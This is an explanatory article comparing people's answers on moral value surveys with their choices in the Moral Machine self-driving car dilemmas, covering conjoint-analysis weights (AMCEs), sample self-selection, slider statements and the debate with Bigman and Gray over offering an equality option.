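# Moral Dilemma Choices and Stated Values: The Moral Machine Compared with Value Surveys

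## Value surveys and choice experiments

Researchers have two main ways to find out what people think matters morally. In a value survey, people rate or rank general values, such as equality or loyalty, with no particular case to decide. In a dilemma choice, they pick an outcome in a situation where somebody will suffer whatever happens. The largest collection of dilemma choices comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which visitors made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

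One would expect people's answers to value surveys to agree with their choices in experiments. For example, someone who says that every life counts the same should not choose to spare an executive over a homeless man when a car's brakes fail. But answers and choices can agree in several ways, and a study can find one kind of agreement without another.

### The questionnaires

The Policy Institute at King's describes the World Values Survey as the largest and most widely used academic social survey in the world in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. Since 1981 the survey has collected answers from more than 450,000 people in 120 countries. Its eighth wave began in January 2024 (World Values Survey, 2025). Much of the questionnaire covers subjects that have little to do with morality, such as happiness, trust in institutions, migration and corruption. In the most plainly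 moral part of the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2021, respondents rate 19 actions, including euthanasia and cheating on taxes, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, started from a theory that ten basic values recur across cultures, among them security, achievement, benevolence (care for the people one deals with often) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). The ten form a circle in which neighbouring values go together and opposite ones conflict, so pursuing power tends to get in the way of universalism. In the older Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 abstract terms as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, acknowledged that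 people with little schooling struggle with this format and recommended the simpler Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read a short description of a person and answer the question "How much like you is this person?" One portrait describes a woman who wants "justice for everybody, even for people she doesn't know". The European Social Survey uses 21 such portraits, which most people finish within five minutes.

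These items deliberately describe no situations. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) explains that values in this theory are goals that hold across situations, so the instruments leave context out. Schwartz had seen context affect the results of an older four-item measure of materialism. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people who counted as materialists changed substantially, because the answers reflected the state of the economy as well as the respondents' values.

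The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They hold that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the first part of the original version, people rate how relevant certain considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the second part, they agree or disagree with moral statements. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) revised the questionnaire with data from 25 populations. It split fairness into equality and proportionality (rewards that match contributions), because a person can care about one without the other. The new version has 36 statements, such as "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue", and respondents rate how well each describes them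 from 1 to 5.

The *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* is much narrower. It measures how far ordinary people lean towards utilitarianism, the view that one should always do whatever produces the most well-being overall, counting everybody's well-being equally. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) presented the scale in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, with nine statements that respondents rate on a seven-point scale of agreement. Five concern impartial beneficence, such as the claim that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to somebody whose kidneys have failed. Four concern instrumental harm, such as the claim that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. The two sets of answers were independent in the general population but closely correlated among moral philosophers. Of all these instruments, the Oxford scale comes nearest to a dilemma because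 its harm items include a trade-off, but respondents still rate general claims and do not have to choose who lives.

### What a rating can and cannot show

A rating records how strongly someone endorses a value taken by itself, so a respondent can give top marks to honesty, equality, family and safety without contradiction. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, point out that real decisions often involve weighing values against each other, which the standard moral questionnaires leave out. Schwartz met the same problem, as some respondents call most values highly important, others keep to the middle of the scale, and others rate only a few values highly.

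Researchers often correct for differences in how people use the rating scale by subtracting each person's average rating from each of that person's scores, as GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends for the 21 portraits. For example, someone who rates equality, security and tradition 6, 5 and 4 on a six-point scale has an average of 5 and adjusted scores of +1, 0 and −1. Someone who answers 4, 3 and 2 gets the same adjusted scores, which is appropriate because both people put equality first by the same margin. But someone who answers 6, 6 and 6 gets three zeros, so the correction can't show how that person would rank the values.

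Researchers can also ask people to order values directly. A few items in the World Values Survey do this, for example by telling respondents that most people consider both freedom and equality important and then asking which they would put first. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people pick their most and least important values before they rate the rest. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* has people compare values two at a time, because ratings alone don't distinguish well between values that nearly everybody likes. But even a clear ranking of equality above security doesn't show how much security a person would give up for a given gain in equality.

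Ratings presumably still reflect something about the person, because people's answers are fairly consistent when they are asked again. When Israeli students filled in the portrait questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at between 0.66 and 0.88, depending on the value measured (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match).

The harder limit is that people's priorities can shift with the case. Van den Berg and colleagues imagine a civil servant who generally puts fairness above loyalty. The civil servant refuses to give a friend a permit without the proper procedure. But when the same friend and a stranger are drowning and only one can be saved, the civil servant saves the friend rather than tossing a coin. No single ranking of fairness and loyalty predicts both decisions. Kahane and colleagues describe a similar shift with whole moral principles. Promoting everyone's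 happiness sounds attractive in the abstract, but many people drop it as a sole guide once they see that it could require killing one patient so that his organs can save five others.

People may also be wrong about what influences their moral judgments. The relevance part of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire requires respondents to have a theory of their own thinking. On the website of Haidt's book The Righteous Mind, the questionnaire's designers warned that such theories "may be inaccurate with regard to actual moral judgments", so they added the part with moral statements.

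### The trolley problem and the choice experiment

The best-known dilemma is the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push somebody off a bridge into its path. Acting kills one person and saves five in both versions. Yet Demaree-Cotton and Kahane observe in *Moral Dilemmas* that most philosophers think diverting the trolley is right, while most people think the push is clearly wrong.

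The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the switch case in 1967, in an argument about abortion, and Judith Jarvis Thomson added the footbridge. In Conway and Kahane's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Guy Kahane stresses that neither of them thought the cases hard to judge. The problem was to find a principle that would explain both verdicts. One candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm may be permissible as a side effect of saving others but not as the means of saving them. The death of the person on the side track is a side effect, because the rescue would work just as well if the track were empty. The footbridge rescue would be impossible without the person on the bridge, so harming that person is a means of saving the others.

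Psychologists later used these thought experiments to measure how people make moral judgements. Around 2000, Joshua Greene and colleagues gave dilemmas to people in a brain scanner. They argued that emotional aversion to harm inclines people to refuse the sacrifice, while reasoning about outcomes inclines them to make it. Hundreds of studies followed. People with psychopathic traits turned out to be more willing than others to sacrifice one person to save several, but this probably does not mean that they care most about the general good. Conway argues that the standard dilemmas cannot show why people choose the sacrifice, because in all of them the harmful act also saves the most lives. Some researchers therefore added cases in which the harm did not bring the better result. They found that antisocial traits were associated with less concern about causing harm and, to a smaller degree, less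 concern about outcomes.

One choice in one case is compatible with many motives, so a researcher learns more by changing the features of the case and watching which choices change. In a choice experiment, the researcher builds many cases from the same set of features, varies those features at random, and estimates from all the responses how much each feature affected the decisions. This is conjoint analysis, and the Moral Machine applied it to car crashes. Respondents never have to say whether age matters. If they spare children more often than old men in otherwise comparable scenes, age matters to them, and researchers can express the size of the effect in percentage points.

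A weight of this kind is relative, since sparing one group means sacrificing the other and nobody can give both top marks. But it has weaknesses that a rating lacks. It can measure only the features that the designer put into the cases. The Moral Machine also forced a choice between two options, with no way to answer "treat them the same", so a visitor who thought age irrelevant still had to sacrifice either the young or the old. That indifference would show up only across many scenes, as a nearly even split.

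### "Stated preferences"

The term "stated preference" causes a good deal of confusion because researchers use it in two ways. Economists call any answer about a hypothetical choice a stated preference, in contrast to a revealed preference, which they infer from what people actually buy or do. By that usage, all 40 million Moral Machine choices are stated preferences, since the dilemmas were hypothetical. The Moral Machine team instead used the term for the sliders on which visitors could mark how much a factor mattered to them. A sentence such as "stated preferences differed from revealed ones" can therefore mean either that hypothetical choices differed from real behavior or that slider settings differed from choices in the dilemmas.

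Plainer terms avoid this confusion. A direct statement is a person's explicit answer about how much a factor should count or what rule should hold, such as the slider answers. A dilemma choice is a decision between two outcomes in an imagined case. A real-stakes choice is one whose outcome somebody carries out, such as making a donation or giving a shock. Dilemma choices can differ from real-stakes choices, and Demaree-Cotton and Kahane note that judging a hypothetical dilemma is rather different from facing one.

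Value surveys are further removed from dilemma choices than direct statements are. A respondent who rates equality highly has not said whether a car should ignore age. They might believe equality means an equal chance of a full lifespan, which would favour saving the child.

### Four meanings of agreement

A finding that people's stated priorities track their choices can mean several things. It may mean that the factors come in the same order, so that people say the number of lives matters more than age and choose accordingly. It may mean that the factors have the same relative strength, so that if number counts twice as much as age in what people say, it also counts twice as much in what they choose. Relative strength is harder to test because a step on a seven-point scale and a percentage point have no common unit. The finding may instead be about individuals, meaning that the people who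 say age matters most are also the ones who most often spare the young. Or it may be about countries, meaning that in countries where people say age matters more, it also has more influence on their choices.

Which of these someone needs depends on their purpose. A legislature that wants to know what the public cares about most needs only the order. An engineer who must set an actual trade-off also needs the strengths, and anyone who hopes to predict a particular person's decisions from a questionnaire needs agreement at the level of individuals.

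Agreement of one sort does not guarantee another. The table gives weights from 0 to 10 for three invented respondents.

| Respondent | Number of lives, stated | Number of lives, from choices | Age, stated | Age, from choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The averages match exactly in order and strength, but only B's choices are consistent with what B says. A says that numbers matter far more than age, then gives age slightly more weight when choosing, while C does the opposite. Across the three people, the correlation between statements and choices is −1, the lowest possible value.

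The reverse can also happen. Suppose each person's choices implied a weight for the number of lives exactly four points below the one that person had stated, giving weights of 5, 3 and 1. The correlation across people would be perfect, but the average weight would drop to 3, below the 4 for age, reversing the group's order.

Real data show a milder version of the pattern in the table. Schwartz compared the two questionnaires in a sample of Israeli students. The average importance of the ten values correlated at 0.95 between the questionnaires, while individual students' scores for the same value correlated at between 0.44 and 0.70. Some of that gap is probably noise, since each score rests on only a few items and errors in individual scores tend to cancel out in an average. The weaker individual correlations therefore don't prove that people contradict themselves. It would be surprising if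 a value survey and the Moral Machine's crash scenarios agreed more closely than two questionnaires that one author built to measure the same ten values.

Comparing countries is also difficult because people in different places fill in questionnaires differently. Atari and colleagues cite research in which Iranians' and Americans' patterns of answers to the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire differed too much for their raw scores to be compared. A shortened version failed a similar test of comparability across 27 countries. A gap between two national averages may therefore reflect habits of answering as much as moral priorities, and if the same gap did not appear in dilemma choices, the discrepancy would be hard to interpret.

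## How the Moral Machine turned choices into preference weights

In each Moral Machine scene, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The visitor sees a picture of each of the two possible outcomes and clicks on the preferable one. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions made between 23 June 2016, when the site opened, and 20 December 2017. They came from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, an average of roughly 17 each. The analysis left out the answers that visitors gave on the sliders.

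### How the site built a crash

Visitors play sessions of 13 scenes. Twelve cover six dimensions, with two scenes for each, in shuffled order, and the other is entirely random. Each side of a scene has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, an elderly woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

| Dimension | Who faces whom | Distinct pairings |
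|---|---|---|
| Species | Pets against the same number of humans | 193,038 |
| Social status | Characters of lower perceived status (such as a homeless person) against the same number of higher status (such as an executive) | 58,547 |
| Gender | Each female character against her male counterpart | 791 |
| Age | Children or ordinary adults against older characters of the same gender | 461 |
| Fitness | Large people or ordinary adults against fitter characters of the same gender | 461 |
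| Number | A group against a copy of itself with one to four extra characters | 1,168,629 |

The matching makes the choices easier to interpret. In a gender scene, a female doctor faces a male doctor and a girl faces a boy, so age and profession can't explain why a visitor spares the female characters. In a number scene, every kind of character in the smaller group also appears in the larger one. The site drew the larger group's extra characters from the whole cast, though, so an extra character was sometimes a cat.

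Three more factors vary across all of these scenes. The site randomly sets which group dies if the car stays on course. It also sets whether one group is riding in the car or both are crossing the road, which gives three arrangements. The pedestrian signal may be absent, or it may make a given group's crossing legal or illegal. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions of each of the 1,421,927 pairings in the table, or 25,594,686 scenes. The entirely random scenes come from a pool of about 14 billion combinations.

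Most of the 26 million scenes the site could build are about number, which has some 2,500 times as many possible pairings as age. Even so, every complete session showed visitors two scenes about each.

### From clicks to weights

The method comes from Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, who developed it for political choices such as voting. They introduced the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. In the Moral Machine a profile is a group of characters together with its situation, and choosing it means sparing the group. For age, the formula is:

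AMCE = Σ [ P(spare | younger, s) − P(spare | older, s) ] × p(s)

Here *s* is one complete setting of everything else in the scene, including the opposing group. The bracket is the difference that age makes in that setting, p(*s*) is the setting's weight, and the sum runs over all settings.

The weights matter whenever a factor has more influence in some settings than in others. Suppose youth raises the chance of being spared by 0.6 in scenes without a signal, and by 0.3 both when a group crosses legally and when it crosses illegally. If 60% of scenes have no signal and the other two types make up 20% each, the average effect across all scenes is 0.48. Giving the three types equal weight lowers it to 0.40. The Moral Machine showed scenes without signals more often, so Awad and colleagues reweighted the data to keep that design choice from affecting the results.

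The estimate also assumes that a person would give the same answer to a scene wherever it comes in the session and whichever outcome appears on the left. A second assumption is that chance determines the features of each scene, so they are unrelated to who is answering. Awad and colleagues checked the first assumption by estimating all nine effects separately for each of the thirteen scenes in a session, and for the left and right sides of the screen. The estimates differed only slightly, and never enough to reverse a preference.

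Some combinations could not occur. Passengers cannot jaywalk, for example, so comparing all passengers with all pedestrians would have mixed the effect of riding in the car with the effect of the signals. The team therefore compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenes without signals, and lawful with unlawful crossing only when both groups were on foot.

Under these assumptions, an AMCE is the difference between two averages. Calculating it requires no assumptions about how people decide, whether by weighing all nine factors or by following a rule such as "never swerve".

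### The nine results

From the strongest to the weakest, respondents preferred to spare:

1. humans over pets
2. more characters over fewer
3. younger characters over older ones (0.49)
4. people crossing legally over people crossing illegally
5. people of higher status over people of lower status
6. fit people over large people
7. women over men
8. pedestrians over passengers
9. whoever would survive if the car stayed on course (0.06)

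The status result comes only from comparing executives with homeless people. Two structural features of the scene, whether the car swerves and whether the victims are passengers, had the least influence, less than any personal feature, even gender.

Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that the AMCE of 0.49 for age is the probability of sparing the younger group minus the probability of sparing the older group when the car must spare one of them. Since one side always survives, the two probabilities add up to 1. If *y* is the probability of sparing the younger side, then *y* − (1 − *y*) = 0.49, which gives *y* = 0.745. Respondents spared the younger side about 74.5% of the time and the older side about 25.5%, so 0.49 is neither the share of people who prefer to save the young nor how often respondents saved them. "Younger" is relative here, since some of these scenes set ordinary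 adults against the elderly or children against ordinary adults. By the same arithmetic, the 0.06 for staying on course corresponds to a split of 53% to 47%.

The 74.5% is a marginal mean, the share of times people choose an option with a given feature. Some studies emphasize marginal means and others emphasize AMCEs. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment on AI regulation with 14,239 respondents, reports marginal means in its main text and AMCEs in a supplement. An AMCE of 0.49 in one study and a marginal mean of 0.745 in another may represent the same preference.

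The size of an AMCE also depends on which contests the researchers include. Most conjoint experiments draw each side's attributes separately, so with two age groups, half of the contests would set young against young or old against old. Age cannot decide those contests, so each side would survive half the time. The young would then survive in (0.745 + 0.5) / 2 = 62.25% of their contests and the old in 37.75% of theirs. The AMCE would be 0.245, half as large as before, even though people's preferences would be the same.

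Late in the data collection, the Moral Machine added a small number of scenes with similar groups on both sides, but Awad and colleagues kept them out of the main results. They expected that including such scenes in equal proportion would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status but leave the effect of number unchanged. Number would then almost certainly replace species at the top of the list. They thought this would make the comparison unfair, which seems right, because a scene always sets more characters against fewer and staying against swerving. Counting only scenes where the two sides differ on the factor being measured treats all nine factors alike, but it means these AMCEs are not comparable with those from an ordinary conjoint experiment.

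The entirely random scenes gave a second set of estimates, for single characters. Respondents were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone adult man or woman, and 16 points less likely to spare a lone cat. They favored the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most. The criminal ranked second to last, below the dog. These gaps are much smaller than the one for age, probably in part because a lone character often faced a larger group, and many respondents would have saved the larger group regardless of who the lone character was.

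### What an average can hide

Suppose 90% of people ignore gender and the other 10% always save women. The first group decides by other things, such as the signal, which the site varies at random, so women survive in half of that group's choices. Overall, people spare women 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55% of the time and men 45% of the time, so the AMCE is 0.10. Nobody in this population has a slight preference for saving women, although that would be the natural way to summarize the result.

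The same reasoning applies to the strongest findings. If 49% of visitors always spared the younger side and 51% ignored age, the AMCE for age would be 0.49. That probably didn't happen, but the global average cannot rule it out.

The sign of an AMCE can also mislead. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that an AMCE can point the opposite way from the majority's preference even when every respondent is rational. A small example in the style of the Moral Machine shows how this can happen.

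Imagine 100 people who judge scenes with women on one side and men on the other. In a quarter of the scenes only the women are crossing legally, in another quarter only the men are, and in the other half the signal doesn't distinguish the groups. Sixty people care mainly about the law. They spare whichever group is crossing legally, and they spare the men when the signal doesn't distinguish the groups. The other forty always spare the women.

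The sixty spare the women in only 25% of scenes, while the forty spare them in all scenes. Together they spare the women 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 100% = 55% of the time, so the AMCE is 0.10 in favour of women. But if the men and the women had the same signal and the hundred people voted, 60 would vote to spare the men and 40 to spare the women.

| Population | Times women survive | AMCE for women | Preference with all else equal |
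|---|---|---|---|
| 90% ignore gender, 10% always save women | 55% | 0.10 | Most people have none |
| Everyone saves women 55 times in 100 | 55% | 0.10 | Everyone leans slightly towards women |
| 60% save men when the law doesn't decide, 40% always save women | 55% | 0.10 | Most people prefer to save men |

This happens because an AMCE combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. In the last population, the minority acts on gender in every scene, whereas the majority acts on it only when the law doesn't settle the choice. Combining the two is useful for forecasting how often people will spare women across many different crashes, because the forecast should give more weight to those who always act on gender. But a claim about what most people want needs other evidence.

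A single session cannot provide that evidence. It contains only two scenes designed to set women against men, and someone who ignores gender has a one in four chance of sparing the women in both. Comparing groups of respondents helps a little. Awad and colleagues split their respondents by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and all nine preferences kept the same direction in every group they examined. Men, for example, also favoured sparing women, though less strongly than women did. But each group could still contain a minority with strong preferences.

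### Who took part

The Moral Machine's participants were volunteers who came across the site and stopped playing when they liked, rather than a recruited sample. About 586,000 of the 2.3 million participants, roughly a quarter, gave demographic information, because the survey was optional and the site added it only four months after launch. Most of those who answered were men (27% were women), had gone through college and were in their twenties or thirties.

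Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is self-selected and that policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer. They also argue that the sample resembles the internet-connected, technically minded people who are likely to adopt driverless cars first. That may be true, but the cars will also affect pedestrians who never buy one.

If the visitors were a random sample of the population of interest, the age estimate's standard error of 0.0008 would put the true value between about 0.488 and 0.492. But if people who enjoy trolley problems think differently from people who avoid them, the error could be many times larger, and another 40 million responses from the same kind of visitor would not reduce it.

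The team tested how much the mix of respondents mattered by reweighting its American data. It divided people into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and compared each cell's share of Moral Machine respondents with its share of people in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. It then gave more weight to respondents from underrepresented cells and less to those from overrepresented ones. The team dropped 20 cells that had no Moral Machine respondents, which together held less than 4% of the people in the government survey. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. The five strongest preferences kept their order and nearly the same size.

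This is reassuring about age, gender, income and education, but it is a weak test of self-selection. Awad and colleagues had found that demographic characteristics had little effect on people's choices across the worldwide sample. If older women answer much as young men do, giving them more weight will hardly change the result. Participants may still differ from other people in ways the survey did not measure, such as an interest in technology or a willingness to treat deciding who dies as a game. As the team points out, reweighting assumes that the participants in a cell resemble the people in that cell who did not take part. The team did not repeat the exercise for the other 129 countries it analysed.

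There is also no obvious way to combine countries. The worldwide figures give more influence to countries with many visitors, such as the United States, Russia and Germany. Weighting countries equally would make Luxembourg count as much as China, while weighting them by population would let a few large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues discuss all three options, call each justifiable but open to criticism, and leave the sample unweighted.

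The team also checked whether the way people used the site affected the results. Some visitors played many sessions, and some may have changed their answers after seeing a summary of their choices. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same when the team kept only each person's first complete session. Visitors who opened the written description of a scene showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures, so the published effects may be slightly too small.

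### How many passengers for one pedestrian?

The nine AMCEs don't show how people would trade one factor against another. Age scenes always had equal numbers on both sides, and number scenes always had matching characters. Visitors could face a choice between one child and two pensioners only in the random scene in each session. Age and number both had large effects, but an engineer can't work out from those effects how many older people the public would sacrifice to save a child.

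Economists usually estimate such exchange rates with a random-utility model. Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) applied one to self-driving cars in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, a survey financed by the universities of Augsburg and Gothenburg. The 1,317 respondents came from a Swedish online panel and were stratified by sex, age and education. In the scenario, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car, which can either hit the rock, killing everyone inside, or swerve and kill the people on a pedestrian crossing. Respondents decided how to program the car for ten combinations of one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians, making 12,815 choices in total.

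The model assigns each option a value, to which it adds a random term for everything that the researchers cannot observe:

V(continue) = *a* + *b* × passengers killed

V(swerve) = *c* × pedestrians killed

People choose the option with the higher total. With a standard assumption about the random terms, the probability of continuing is 1 / (1 + e^(V(swerve) − V(continue))). The researchers look for the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best explain the choices, and let these values differ from person to person. When all the victims were adults and the pedestrians were crossing properly, the averages were *a* = 6.21, *b* = −1.87 and *c* = −1.97.

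The ratio of *c* to *b* is 1.05, so the average respondent gave one more dead pedestrian about as much weight as one more dead passenger. But the constant *a* adds a large fixed amount to the value of continuing, however many people would die. With one pedestrian and four passengers, continuing has a value of 6.21 − 4 × 1.87 = −1.27 and swerving has a value of −1.97, so a person with these average values would usually sacrifice the four passengers. With a fifth passenger, the value of continuing falls to −3.14 and swerving is better. The two options have equal value at about 4.4 passengers, of which 3.3 come from the constant and 1.05 from the pedestrian's life.

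Two other randomly assigned groups of respondents saw different pedestrians, who were either jaywalking adults or 10-year-old children crossing properly.

| Pedestrians | Choices that spared them | Passengers traded for each further pedestrian | Passengers needed to justify killing the first pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults crossing properly | 78% | 1.05 | 4.4 |
| Jaywalking adults | 61% | 0.86 | 2.4 |
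| Children | 89% | 1.45 | 5.9 |

So respondents could value an additional passenger and an additional pedestrian equally and still accept killing a pedestrian only if it saved several passengers. What the constant measures is less clear, because in this survey swerving always killed pedestrians and continuing always killed passengers. Habla and colleagues call it an aversion to swerving, but they acknowledge that it could equally reflect a wish to protect pedestrians or a feeling that the passengers brought the danger onto the road. The Moral Machine can separate these explanations because it varied the car's path and the victims' position independently, and both factors had small effects there. The two studies differ in too many ways, including the sample and the cause of the crash, for a comparison to explain why the Swedish respondents favored pedestrians so heavily.

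Averages also hide differences between respondents. With adults crossing properly, 53% of respondents chose to continue in every combination they saw, and another 8% always chose to swerve. These respondents never changed their answer when the numbers changed, so their choices show little about how they would trade one life for another. About two thirds of all choices saved the larger group, but only 24% of respondents did so every time they could.

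Unlike an AMCE, the exchange rates also depend on how the model assumes preferences vary between people. Habla and colleagues chose a distribution in which nobody can regard a death as a benefit, but they also published a simpler version that gives everyone the same preferences. The simpler version gives nearly the same threshold for adults crossing properly, 4.3 passengers. For children, however, it makes each further child worth only about 1.06 passengers, so most of the extra value in the table disappears. The more flexible model fits the data much better, which is a good reason to prefer it. Its threshold of 5.9 passengers for the first child still calls for caution, because no car in the survey carried more than five.

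## What people say when asked for the rule directly

A click in the Moral Machine shows which of two crashes a person prefers, but not whether they think age or gender should count when an engineer programs a car. Soon after judging their 13 scenes, visitors who agreed to help the team understand their decisions could answer that question on a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider ran from a baby on the left to an elderly person on the right. Users moved it towards the lives they wanted to save, and further the more they thought age should matter. They could put it in the middle if they wanted the car to treat young and old the same.

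*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports where 585,531 Moral Machine users left the sliders that asked for their views on the nine factors in the dilemmas. The team published these results after critics objected that the experiment gave people no way to ask for equal treatment. This is probably the closest comparison between direct statements and dilemma choices, because the same people gave both in a single visit.

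### Eight matches and one gap

The table shows the slider results next to the AMCEs from the dilemma choices, which Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) list in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*.

| Preference | AMCE from choices | Commonest slider setting |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | Favours humans |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | Favours more |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | Favours younger |
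| Lawful over unlawful crossing | 0.35 | Favours lawful |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | Equal |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | Equal |
| Women over men | 0.12 | Equal |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | Equal |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | Equal |

The top four factors strongly affected people's choices, and most users also said they should matter. The bottom four had weak effects, and users most often said they should make no difference. Status was the only exception, because users most often said it should make no difference, yet it influenced choices as much as lawfulness did. About 67.5% of decisions spared the executives rather than the homeless people. Awad and colleagues think the choices may reveal an implicit bias against poorer victims, and that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

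For the group as a whole, the slider answers and the dilemma choices agree in direction and roughly in rank order. In the table, "equal" means that the middle of the slider was the most common setting, but most users may not have chosen it. The middle also had no label, so a user who chose it may have firmly believed that cars must ignore fitness, or may have had no view about fitness.

### Where the sliders started

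The site set each slider's starting position to a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices the user had just made. Someone who had saved the young would usually find the age slider already set towards the baby, and leaving it there counted as saying that age should matter. Some of the agreement between choices and stated preferences was therefore present before users moved any sliders.

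Awad and colleagues defend the data by pointing out that more than 99% of the users who saw the page moved at least one slider. This is weak evidence, since a user could move one slider and leave the other eight. The number of people who moved a given slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, so for the least-used slider, about two thirds of the "statements" in the first analysis were the site's own estimates. Their second analysis is a better defence, because it counts only the people who moved each slider and still finds the same eight matches and the same gap.

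The second analysis only partly solves the problem, because a person who moves a slider may stop close to where it began. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that people were also reluctant to contradict decisions they had made a moment earlier. Many users moved the sliders for age and number of lives nearer to the middle, but most of them stopped short of it. According to Awad and colleagues, some users were invited to the survey before they saw the results page, and others were invited after it. The page summarised a user's choices and compared them with other people's, so those who had already seen it had an extra reason to be consistent. Comparing the two groups would show how much the summary mattered, but the published figures combine them.

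The starting positions must also have been inaccurate for many people, because two age scenes reveal little about anyone. A user who ignored age could have spared the younger side both times by chance and then found the slider set towards the baby. Dragging it back to the middle would correct the site's mistake. So users who moved a slider weren't necessarily disagreeing with their own choices.

None of this shows whether individuals' choices agree with their statements. There appears to be no published correlation between individual users' slider settings and their choices. Awad (2017), in the master's thesis *Moral Machine*, plotted early slider settings for the whole sample and compared groups by gender, politics and religion. The 2020 reply gives the overall distributions. Distributions of statements and choices can match perfectly even when individuals' statements and choices differ,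 as with the invented respondents A, B and C.

The starting positions would also inflate any correlation calculated from the slider data, because an untouched slider matches the respondent's choices by design. A clean test would start the sliders at random points or ask for the direct statements before showing any dilemmas.

### Adding a third answer

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, critics of the Moral Machine, asked people how cars should be programmed instead of showing them crash scenes. For the main study in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020), they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. Removing 647 people who failed attention checks left 2,352.

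Each participant answered eight questions, one for every Moral Machine factor except species. One question was whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. Of the participants, 1,129 were randomly assigned to this forced choice, and the other 1,223 also had an equality option, to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

When they had to choose, 87.7% of participants saved women, 96.1% saved children and 99.6% saved the larger group. Bigman and Gray regard this as a successful replication of the Moral Machine, and the preferences do point the same way. But the majorities are much larger than in the Moral Machine, where visitors spared women in about 56% of their decisions. This is probably because a question about gender alone leaves out everything else that could decide the choice, such as the signal or the car's path, so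 even a slight preference is enough to put nearly everyone on the same side.

The equality option changed the results substantially. With this option, 97.9% wanted cars to treat men and women equally. For age, 77.3% chose equality, 22.2% wanted to save children and 0.5% wanted to save the elderly. Equality was the most common answer to every question except the one about numbers, where 60.0% still wanted the car to save more lives.

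In another of their studies, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One decided only by structural features, such as how many people are in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. Because the second car combined several personal features, somebody who wanted cars to protect children but was appalled at protecting the rich had to accept both or neither. The result therefore doesn't show that nine in ten people want cars to ignore age. Nor does it count against saving the larger group, which both cars would do.

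Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars that discriminate by race. This is a good reason to doubt that a forced choice reveals the rule people want. The argument is most convincing for features such as race and status, where people disown the bias as soon as they are asked about it. The thought experiment doesn't show whether people would also disown a preference for children.

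### The wording of "equally"

Awad and colleagues objected that the equality option had an unfair advantage. The first two answers in each question mentioned killing, whereas the third referred only to treating lives equally. They suggested that the same policy could be described as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Some participants may have assumed that nobody would die if they picked the third answer.

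Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a further study of 843 Americans, the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For half of the eight questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the main study. The table shows three of the questions, with figures Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair report from the supplementary data.

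| Question | Forced choice | Chose equality, first wording | Chose equality, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men or women | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Elderly people or children | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Fewer people or more | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

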